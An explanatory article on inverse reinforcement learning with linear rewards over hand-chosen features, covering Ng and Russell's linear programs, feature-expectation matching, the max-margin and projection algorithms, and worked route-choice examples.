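# Linear Reward Functions over Hand-Chosen Features in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

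## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is a linear reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an expert is pursuing from a record of the expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is useful when people can perform a task but cannot write down its reward. Driving is the usual example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They added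 that, in practice, engineers often tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

The classic algorithms, from 2000 to about 2010, assumed a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state or action, such as "in the right lane", given to the learner as a number. A designer chose the features beforehand, and the algorithm learned only the weights.

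### The forward problem and its inverse

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state from a given state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the state and is written R(s). Letting it depend on the action as well changes little in what follows. A cost is a negative reward.

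A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The value of a policy π from a state s₀ is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

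The inverse problem replaces R in this list with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The task is to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense.

Control engineers had asked a version of this question decades earlier. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a known control law, a fixed rule that turns a machine's measured state into a control signal, rather than from recorded behaviour. He looked for all the performance indices under which that law is optimal. For linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses, he showed that a stable control law is optimal for some loss of this kind if and only if its return difference (one plus the gain around the feedback loop) has absolute value at least one at every frequency. These losses were already weighted sums of fixed terms,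 the squares and products of the system's variables, with only the coefficients unknown.

The name "inverse reinforcement learning" goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, treat Kalman's term and Russell's as two names for learning the hidden objectives of behaviour from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms under the newer name in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

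### When is a given policy optimal?

Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward function that makes a known policy optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states and the expert's policy is deterministic. Number the actions separately in each state so that the expert always takes action 1, which loses no generality. Let P₁ be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state after action 1, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for some other action a. Write R and V as vectors with one entry per state. The value of following the expert then satisfies

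V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Now compare actions. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does there, so only the next state matters, and the expert's policy is optimal exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every entry, for every alternative a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than the expert's.

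The condition that the expert's policy is optimal amounts to a list of linear inequalities on the reward R, one for each state and each alternative action, because everything else in the condition is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) sets out this derivation. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the inequalities hold strictly if and only if the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

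Suppose there are two states and two actions, "go to state 1" and "go to state 2", which always succeed, and an expert who always goes to state 2. Both states lead to the same future under this policy, so V(2) − V(1) = R(2) − R(1), and the condition reduces to R(2) ≥ R(1).

### Why the problem is ill-posed

Half of all possible reward pairs pass that test, including (0, 1), (−100, 3), (5, 5) and (0, 0). The last is a well-known problem because a reward of zero everywhere gives every policy a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward therefore fits any behaviour in any Markov decision process, as does any other constant reward.

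Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of the problem. An obvious repair is to demand that the expert's policy be the only optimal one. That excludes the constant rewards, but it does not help much, as Vaidyanath, in the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains in a walk-through of the paper: vectors arbitrarily close to zero still qualify. In the two-state case, a difference of one millionth between R(2) and R(1) is enough. More data would not settle the matter either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), crediting the observation to Russell's 1998 paper, note that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. (Identifiability theory, which asks what would determine it, comes up again with the question of convexity.)

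### Two linear programs

Since the condition leaves so many candidates, an algorithm needs some further preference among them. Ng and Russell's was to favour rewards that separate the expert's action from its rivals as widely as possible, and, among those, rewards that are small and mostly zero. For a tabular reward, with a separate unknown number for each state, the problem is to maximise

Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R]ₛ − λ‖R‖₁

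subject to the optimality condition and to a bound, |R(s)| ≤ Rmax, in every state. The first term takes each state in turn and measures the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one. The second subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Without the bound, multiplying R by ever larger numbers could widen the gaps for ever. With one auxiliary variable per state for the minimum, and some more for the absolute values, the problem becomes a linear program: a linear objective under linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently.

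In the two-state case the objective is 2(R(2) − R(1)) − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). The best solution is R(1) = −Rmax and R(2) = Rmax when λ is below 2, and zero in both states when λ is above 2. Larger problems also have a threshold above which the penalty makes the reward zero in every state, and a common approach is to set λ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. In this example, the expert's behaviour determined only the order of the two states, and the size of the rewards came entirely from Rmax, which the analyst chose.

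Even so, the heuristics can do well on small problems. Zhu and colleagues gave the program the full optimal policy for a 16-by-16 grid in which moves sometimes miss their intended square. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same direction, and a random guess should score about 0), and its optimal policy matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states. The computation took 1.65 seconds. The method is much less suited to recorded behaviour that is not optimal for any single reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that when an expert pursues one subgoal after another, solving the program directly is likely to return the zero reward.

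A table of rewards also needs one unknown per state, which is hopeless when the states are, say, all the positions and speeds of a car. For large or infinite state spaces Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a linear one:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_d f_d(s)

Here f₁ to f_d are fixed functions of the state, and the weights w₁ to w_d are the only unknowns. The value of a policy is therefore also linear in the weights, with V = w₁V₁ + … + w_d V_d, where Vᵢ is the policy's value when fᵢ alone is the reward. The optimality condition is still that the expected value of the next state must be at least as high after the expert's action as after any other. It is still a set of linear inequalities, but they now apply to the weights.

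An infinite state space produces infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm checks only a large sample of states. The chosen functions may also be unable to express any reward, apart from trivial ones, that makes the expert exactly optimal, so Ng and Russell turned the inequalities into a soft penalty. For each sampled state, let x be the expected value of the expert's action minus that of an alternative. The algorithm maximizes the sum, over the sampled states, of the smallest p(x) among the alternatives, where p(x) = x if x is positive or zero and p(x) = 2x if it is negative, so violations count double. With a bound on the weights, this is again a linear program.

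Both programs assume that the analyst knows the expert's whole policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm uses the same linear reward but needs only sampled trajectories. It starts with a list containing one random policy, finds weights under which the expert outperforms the policies on the list, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, judges the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

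### Features, weights and feature expectations

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng built their method around a linear reward. Their feature map f assigns each state a vector of k numbers, each between 0 and 1, and they assume that the true reward is R(s) = w·f(s) for some unknown weight vector w. To compute w·f(s), you multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. They also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. One of their test problems used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states, but the features recorded only which of 64 square blocks the agent was in, so the learner had 64 weights to find.

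The main consequence takes three lines. Average the value of a policy π over the starting states, and substitute the linear reward:

value of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ w·f(sₜ) | π]

= w·E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ) | π] = w·μ(π)

The second line replaces R(s) with w·f(s). The third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are constants and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The remaining expectation is a vector, μ(π), called the feature expectations of the policy. Each entry is the discounted total of one feature that the policy accumulates on average.

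This identity splits value into a part that depends only on behaviour, μ(π), and a part that depends only on preferences, w. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value for any w, and an analyst can establish this without knowing w.

The expert's feature expectations are also easy to estimate by summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over the demonstrations. This doesn't require knowing the reward. Cutting each demonstration off after enough steps adds little error, because the discount factor makes the rest of the sum small.

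Suppose an agent flips a biased coin once, at the start, and then follows policy π₁ throughout with probability p and policy π₂ otherwise. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average p·μ(π₁) + (1 − p)·μ(π₂).

### Three routes to work

A driver has three routes to work. The features are motorway miles, local miles and left turns, and the driver's true weights are (−1, −2, −0.5). The weights are negative because the driver prefers fewer miles and fewer left turns. The commute is short, so there is no discounting, and each feature is a total over the route.

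| Route | Motorway miles | Local miles | Left turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | −12.5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | −13.5 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 0 | −14 |

Route A is the best, although it is the longest. Over many mornings, the driver takes A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time, and never C. The average features are therefore 0.8 × (10, 1, 1) + 0.2 × (2, 5, 3) = (8.4, 1.8, 1.4). Applying the weights to these gives −8.4 − 3.6 − 0.7 = −12.7. Averaging the rewards of the two routes gives the same result, 0.8 × (−12.5) + 0.2 × (−13.5) = −12.7, consistent with the identity.

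The problem is ill-posed because an observer who sees only the routes cannot determine the true weights. Weights of zero make all three routes equally good, so they are consistent with any choice. Doubling the true weights doubles every reward without changing the ranking.

Assuming that the driver is always optimal makes the inference worse here. A driver who takes A on some mornings and B on others can always be optimal only if the two routes score the same. Under the true weights, A scores 1 more than B, so the assumption rules those weights out. It allows (−1, −2, 0), under which A and B both score −12 and C scores −14, and the observer would conclude that a driver who dislikes left turns does not mind them. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert tries to maximise the reward, not that it succeeds, and value = w·μ(π) holds for any policy, optimal or not.

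## Why did researchers choose the features by hand and add them up?

Engineers who wanted a robot or a simulated car to behave well usually knew what mattered but not how much, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving example. With a linear reward, the designer chooses the features and the algorithm learns their weights from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng point out in a footnote that naming the goal in plain English is not enough. The "true" reward in driving may be personal happiness, but an algorithm needs a function of the car's position and the traffic, and nobody knows how to write happiness that way.

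Ng and Russell also had computational reasons for using linear rewards. As Shi and Knox (2026) summarise in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, they argued that linear rewards are necessary for the computation to be feasible, that they are generally sufficient, and that the designer can put any nonlinearity into the features.

### Robots that already planned with costs

Mobile robots already needed a way to turn several features of the ground into a single cost, and a weighted sum could do this. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) describes the usual division of a robot's software into perception and planning. The perception software computed features for each patch of ground, such as its average colour, the obstacles on it and the density of laser returns. The planning software took a cost map, with one number per patch, and searched for the path with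 the lowest total cost.

Engineers turned the features into costs with hand-designed rules, then watched the robot drive and adjusted the rules, often many at a time. Ratliff and colleagues kept the software that computed the features and the software that used the costs, and learned only the mapping between them. They chose a linear mapping, although they noted that their method extends to nonlinear ones. A linear mapping lets engineers build in what they already know. For instance, they can require the cost of one area to be at least twice that of another by adding another linear inequality on the weights.

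### Rewards for places nobody has demonstrated

Ratliff and colleagues wanted to train on several maps, with different starting points and goals, and then plan on new ones. A table of state rewards cannot transfer to a new map, because the reward for a cell on one map has no meaning on another.

Feature weights let an observer score a route the commuter has never driven. Suppose a new road creates a fourth route, D, with 6 motorway miles, 2 local miles and 1 left turn. Under the weights (−1, −2, −0.5) its reward is −6 − 4 − 0.5 = −10.5, so the driver should switch to it from route A, which scores −12.5. An observer who had learned only one number for each of routes A, B and C could not predict whether the driver would take D.

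In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues learned how much Pittsburgh taxi drivers value kinds of road, rather than particular roads, so that the model would also apply where a driver had never been. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) set out to overcome the limits of linear rewards, but it still credits predetermined features with generalising better than a direct mapping from states to rewards and with letting a learned reward transfer to any scenario that has the same features.

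### Too many rewards fit

Researchers also had to restrict the reward because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) show this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting unknowns. Suppose an observer knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the exact probability of every action in every state. With 16,384 states and four actions, a general reward on state-action pairs has 65,536 unknowns. The action probabilities supply only 49,152 independent numbers, three per state, because the four must sum to one. The observer therefore has to add restrictions, and could assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known or give the reward a known form with few parameters. A form with 64 weights, for example, would have far fewer unknowns than 49,152.

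This narrows the choice without settling it, because weights of zero still fit any behaviour.

### Older additive models

Decision analysts were adding up scores for separate attributes long before inverse reinforcement learning existed, and they worked out when it is legitimate. In multi-attribute utility theory, an outcome has several attributes, such as the speed x of a car and the number y of people in the street. Utility is additive if it splits into one function per attribute:

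u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y)

The condition for this is additive independence: a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, and not on how the attributes go together. Consider two gambles:

- an even chance of driving fast in a crowded street or slowly in an empty one;
- an even chance of driving fast in an empty street or slowly in a crowded one.

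Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of driving fast through a crowd or slowly on an empty road, and a second gives an even chance of driving fast on an empty road or slowly through a crowd. Both give a 50% chance of driving fast and a 50% chance of a crowd, so any utility that adds a speed term to a crowd term ranks them equally. A careful driver much prefers the second, and no such utility can represent that preference.

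The condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Fix reference levels x₀ and y₀. Indifference between all such pairs of gambles means that u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y). Therefore

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)],

where the first term depends only on x and the bracket only on y.

With a linear reward, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), which depends on the average total of each feature and not on which features occurred together. If a combination matters, the designer has to add a feature for it. For example, taxi drivers might avoid the interstate at rush hour, so Ziebart and colleagues included a feature for interstate miles driven at that time, in addition to the one for all interstate miles.

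Economists had a closer precursor, because they too inferred preferences from observed choices. In random utility theory, as Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the utility of an alternative a is

β₁f₁(a) + … + β_K f_K(a) + ε.

The f's are features the analyst observes, the β's are unknown weights, and ε is what the chooser knows and the analyst does not. If the ε's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing an alternative is proportional to exp(weighted sum / scale constant). A commuter who usually takes route A but sometimes takes route B is then no longer inconsistent with the true weights, because on some mornings an unobserved factor makes B the better choice.

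Rawat and Rust trace the line from McFadden's work on single choices (1973) to Rust's extension to sequences of choices (1987), known as dynamic discrete choice. There, too, the reward is often a weighted sum of known functions, and the weighted sum saves the same labour. For each state and action, let M(s, a) be the expected discounted total of every feature from that point on. It satisfies

M(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[M(s′, a′)],

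where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. No weights appear in this equation. An analyst who has estimated the choice probabilities from data can solve it once and then test any weights by multiplication. M(s, a) is the feature expectations of the previous section, started from a given state and action. Rawat and Rust present this calculation with an estimator that Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, seven years before Ng and Russell's paper.

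The economists also wanted to predict behavior under new conditions, much as the roboticists wanted to plan on new maps. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to predict the effect of a cut from past changes. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates.

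### What the features were

The best-known early studies used short feature lists. The taxi list below comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion to the taxi paper above.

| Study | Task | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Highway driving in a simulator | 15 indicators: 5 for the car's lane, counting off-road left and right as lanes, and 10 for the distance to the nearest car in that lane |
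| Ziebart and colleagues | Taxi routes in Pittsburgh | 22 counts: miles of road by type, speed and number of lanes, and number of turns of each kind |
| Ratliff and colleagues | Robot routes on a satellite image | 5 colour classes, plus smoothed copies |
| Ratliff and colleagues | Robot routes on laser scans from a helicopter | Means and standard deviations of elevation, reflectance, hue, saturation and local shape, plus smoothed copies |

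The driving features cover much less than what Abbeel and Ng say drivers care about. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, so speed did not need a feature. No feature recorded lane changes or cars in other lanes. These features were still enough for the learner to imitate five driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous.

Abbeel and Ng used ten distance indicators to avoid a common problem with weighted sums. A single weight on distance would make each extra metre worth the same, whether the next car was touching the bumper or far ahead. They instead rounded the distance to the nearest car length, from −7 to +2, and gave each value its own indicator, with 0 meaning a collision. The reward can then vary in any way across those ten values and still be linear in the weights.

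A colour class describes only the cell itself, but the smoothed copies in the robot studies let the reward also depend on the cell's surroundings. Blurring a class's map gives each cell a number that is higher when more of that colour is nearby, so a weight on the blurred copy can reward a path for staying close to trees without entering them. The robot planner learned to follow roads from one example path and to hide among trees from another.

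In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues asked their expert drivers to rate influences on route choice from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). Accidents had the highest average rating, 4.50, closely followed by construction, the time of day and sporting events, and weather had the lowest, 3.62. The researchers then added features for accidents, congestion and closures from a live traffic service, and for the time of day and the day of the week. They describe no features for sporting events or weather, so the final list also depended on what data they could get.

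### Linear in what?

Any reward on a finite set of states is linear in some features. Give each state its own indicator, with fᵢ(s) = 1 if s is state i and 0 otherwise. Then

w·f(s) = w_s,

and setting each weight to the reward of its state reproduces the whole table. Abbeel and Ng make this point for state-action pairs, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes it for games, with one indicator for each pair of the two players' actions. At the other extreme, a designer who somehow knew the true reward could use it as the only feature, with a weight of 1. To call a reward "linear" therefore says nothing about it until somebody specifies the features.

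With one indicator feature per state, a linear function can represent any reward over those states, but it doesn't help the learner generalize from one state to another. Each weight affects only one state, so a high weight on one stretch of motorway doesn't constrain the weight on the next. The feature expectations become the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and a learner that matches them has to reproduce the expert's visits state by state. The indicators can't be used on a new map because they refer to states on the old one. There are also as many weights as states, which affects how much data a learner needs.

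Useful feature lists lie between these extremes. The 64 block indicators in Abbeel and Ng's grid make 256 cells share each weight. This is correct only if the reward is the same throughout a block, as it was in their experiment because they had generated the true rewards block by block. Rewards on real roads may not be so uniform, so Ziebart and colleagues kept the shared features and added a separate one for every road segment, to absorb whatever made that segment unusually attractive or unpleasant. This addition alone would have brought back the problems of a table, because the model could have fitted the training routes almost exactly, so they also penalised the square of each weight. The weights on kinds of road would still apply in another city, though the corrections for individual segments would not.

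### Where the assumption is still standard

The linear reward remains a common starting point. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) begin their account of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms by assuming that the true reward is linear in features. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) describes the linear setting as common in imitation learning research.

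In recent theoretical work, the reasons are often mathematical. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) studies very large populations of agents, each responding to the population as a whole. Its proof that the learned behaviour is an equilibrium uses the linear reward and matched feature expectations. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, known features keep the reward interpretable and let the algorithm select the observations that are most informative about the weights.

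Shi and Knox learn weights from a person's choices between pairs of hypothetical outcomes rather than from demonstrations. With a linear reward, each answer rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane through the origin, so a well-chosen question can remove about half of the remaining candidates. They also try to make the choice of features more systematic. Following Keeney's (1992) advice to begin with values rather than with the available options, their designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, which can be measured by trip duration. Other objectives have no such obvious measure, and for "minimise collisions" they give the example of peak acceleration or jerk.

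## How does matching feature expectations guarantee performance as good as the expert's?

A learner can perform as well as the expert without ever finding out what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng derived this guarantee from the identity value = w·μ(π). Let w be the true weights, μ_E the expert's feature expectations, and π a policy the learner has found. Then

|value of the expert − value of π| = |w·μ_E − w·μ(π)|

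= |w·(μ_E − μ(π))|

≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂

‖·‖₂ is a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 by assumption, and a vector's length never exceeds the sum of its entries' absolute values, so ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Therefore, if the feature expectations of π are within ε of the expert's, the value of π is within ε of the expert's.

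The bound holds for every admissible w at once, so the learner can choose π without knowing w. Conversely, if the two policies' feature expectations are more than ε apart, a weight vector of length 1 pointing along the gap gives the policies values that differ by more than ε. Ziebart and colleagues therefore call matching both necessary and sufficient for equal performance when the reward is linear. Gammelli and colleagues' textbook version is slightly stricter, requiring the match to hold from every starting state and not only on average over them.

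Inverse reinforcement learning then becomes a search for a policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E.

### Two search algorithms

The max-margin algorithm keeps a list of policies and works in rounds:

1. Start the list with any policy, and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin t.
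3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·f(s), add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

This algorithm is close to Ng and Russell's third, but the limit on the length of w turns step 2 from a linear program into a quadratic one. Step 2 is then the problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group is μ_E alone, and the other is the feature expectations of the listed policies. Step 4 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

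When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list performs within ε of the expert for any true weights, but which policy does so depends on those weights. The designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the computer can mix them. To mix them, it finds the weighted average of the listed feature expectations that lies closest to μ_E and uses the averaging weights as the mixing probabilities. That closest point is at most ε from μ_E, so the mixture satisfies the inequality above for every w. With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, by a theorem of Carathéodory, so a designer choosing by hand needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies.

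The projection algorithm avoids the quadratic program during the search. It keeps one point, μ̄, which starts as the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy. In each round it sets the weights to μ_E − μ̄, computes the best policy for those weights, and moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line joining μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations. It stops when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

### One step on the three routes

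The commuter of the earlier sections takes route A on 80% of mornings and route B on 20%, which gives μ_E = (8.4, 1.8, 1.4) in motorway miles, local miles and left turns. Start the projection algorithm from route C, at (0, 7, 0). The distance to the expert is 9.98, and the first weights are

μ_E − μ̄ = (8.4, −5.2, 1.4).

Under these weights, A scores 80.2, B scores −5.0 and C scores −36.4, so A is the best policy. The closest point to μ_E on the line from C to A is 85.1% of the way along, at (8.51, 1.89, 0.85). The distance to μ_E has fallen from 9.98 to 0.57 in one round.

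The weights that achieved this are poor estimates of the driver's preferences. The true weights are (−1, −2, −0.5), whereas the algorithm's weights reward motorway miles and left turns. They only say in which direction the current mixture differs from the expert. The mixture itself, 85.1% A and 14.9% C, earns −12.72 under the true weights, and the expert earns −12.70. (The true weights here have length 2.29 rather than 1, so the inequality allows a difference of up to 1.30.)

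The next weights are (−0.11, −0.09, 0.55). With these weights, B scores 0.96 and A and C tie at −0.65, so the algorithm adds B. The max-margin algorithm would choose the same routes and would stop here, because a mixture of 80% A and 20% B matches the expert exactly. The projection algorithm can only move along the line from its current point towards B, which reduces the distance from 0.57 to 0.53. The next round selects A again and reduces the distance to 0.49. Progress is slow because the mixture still contains C, which the expert never takes, and a step towards another route reduces C's share only a little.

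### Why the search ends

Theorem 1 of Abbeel and Ng states that both algorithms stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. The number of states does not appear, although it does affect how long each round takes.

The proof is geometric. Let d be the distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and let p be the feature expectations of the new policy. That policy is the best one for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so it scores at least as well on them as the expert does. Hence p lies on or beyond the plane that passes through μ_E at right angles to the line from μ̄ to μ_E. The direction from μ̄ to p therefore cannot be far off the direction to the expert: the cosine of the angle between them is at least d/‖p − μ̄‖. Nor can p be very far away. Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies are more than D = √k/(1 − γ)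 apart. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

(new distance)² ≤ d²(1 − d²/D²).

While the distance d is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(1 − ε²/D²). The distance starts at no more than D, so the algorithm needs at most about (2D²/ε²) ln(D/ε) rounds to reduce it to ε. Substituting for D gives the theorem. The max-margin algorithm does at least as well in each round because it can use any mixture of the policies on its list.

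The logarithm comes from using the worst factor for every step, although the early steps are much better. The inequality implies that 1/d² grows by at least 1/D² in every round, so D²/ε² rounds are enough. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, obtained this improvement by recognising the projection algorithm as the Frank–Wolfe method (1956) from convex optimisation. The feature expectations of all possible mixtures of policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the task is to find its closest point to μ_E. Computing the polytope explicitly is impractical, since even ten states with four actions allow over a million deterministic policies. The Frank–Wolfe method only needs to find the corner furthest in a given direction, which here means computing the best policy for a given reward. Reinforcement learning can already do this.

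This connection also suggested a remedy for the leftover share of route C. In an "away step", the algorithm moves directly away from a bad policy in the current mixture, instead of waiting for that policy's share to shrink. Zahavy and colleagues proved that with away steps the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε². The constant in their bound depends on the shape of the polytope and could be very large, but away steps converged faster in their experiments on a small grid and a driving simulator.

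Each round still requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) also use the feature gap as the reward weights, but improve a single policy a little at a time. A neural network estimates the expected feature totals from each state and action, the quantity M(s, a) of the previous section. On ten simulated control tasks, with a single demonstration of each, the method's average score was 16% higher than that of competing methods. They also learn the features, so the guarantee requires the expert's reward to be a weighted sum of the learned features. They argue that this is likely but cannot ensure it.

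The proof above also assumes that some mixture of policies can reach μ_E. An average over a few demonstrations is only an estimate, and it may lie outside the polytope. Abbeel and Ng deal with this by proving convergence to a small ball around the estimate. (A second theorem, on how many demonstrations the estimate needs, belongs to a later section.)

### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in the highway simulator with the 15 features described in the previous section. The car was faster than all other traffic and could not slow down, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

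The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" left the road only to avoid cars in the right lane. "Right lane nasty" drove beside the road and came back onto it to hit cars in that lane. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else. The lane figures for each style add up to one, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

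| Style | Collisions, expert / learned | Expert's main position | Share of time there, expert / learned | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | Right lane | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | Right lane | 0.470 / 0.576 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | Right lane | 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | Off-road, right | 0.706 / 0.733 | +0.108 |
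| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | Middle lane | 1.000 / 1.000 | +0.009 |

The weights on collisions make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. They are negative for the two careful drivers, positive for the two aggressive ones, and close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars, whose weight on the middle lane was +0.813.

The match is not always close. The nasty expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 32%. Over the six features that Abbeel and Ng report, the distance between expert and learner is about 0.05 for the nice style and 0.19 for the nasty one. The learned policies imitated every style, but that was a qualitative judgement. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so there was no way to check whether the learner's value was close to the expert's.

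### Beating the expert

The inequality at the start of this section contains an absolute value, so it limits how much better than the expert the learner can do, as well as how much worse. Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* points out that the learner will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, likewise notes that the method reproduces every quirk of the expert that a linear function of the features can detect.

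Suppose the new road has opened, but the driver has not noticed route D (6 motorway miles, 2 local miles and 1 left turn) and still alternates between A and B. A learner that matches the driver's feature expectations will still earn −12.7, even if it can take D, which earns −10.5.

Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of each weight, that is, whether more of a feature is good or bad. After flipping the sign of the bad features, all the weights are positive or zero, and they can be scaled to sum to 1. The learner then looks for the policy that achieves

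v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E].

This is a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the expert. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest, so the learner has to maximize that smallest advantage.

For the commuter, more of any feature is bad, so all the weights are negative. The solution is to take D on 48% of mornings and A on 52%, which gives average features of (8.08, 1.48, 1.00), compared with the driver's (8.4, 1.8, 1.4). The learner averages 0.32 fewer motorway miles, 0.32 fewer local miles and 0.4 fewer left turns, so it does better than the driver under any negative weights. Its average reward under the true weights is −11.54. Taking D every day would be better still, but this can't be determined without knowing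 the true weights, because D has slightly more local miles than the driver's average and would be worse for a driver who cared only about local miles.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. It follows that v* is positive only when the expert is suboptimal under every allowed weight vector. In the commuter's case, v* was zero before the new road opened, because the weights (−1, −2, 0) from the first section make both of the driver's routes optimal. No policy was then guaranteed to improve on the driver's.

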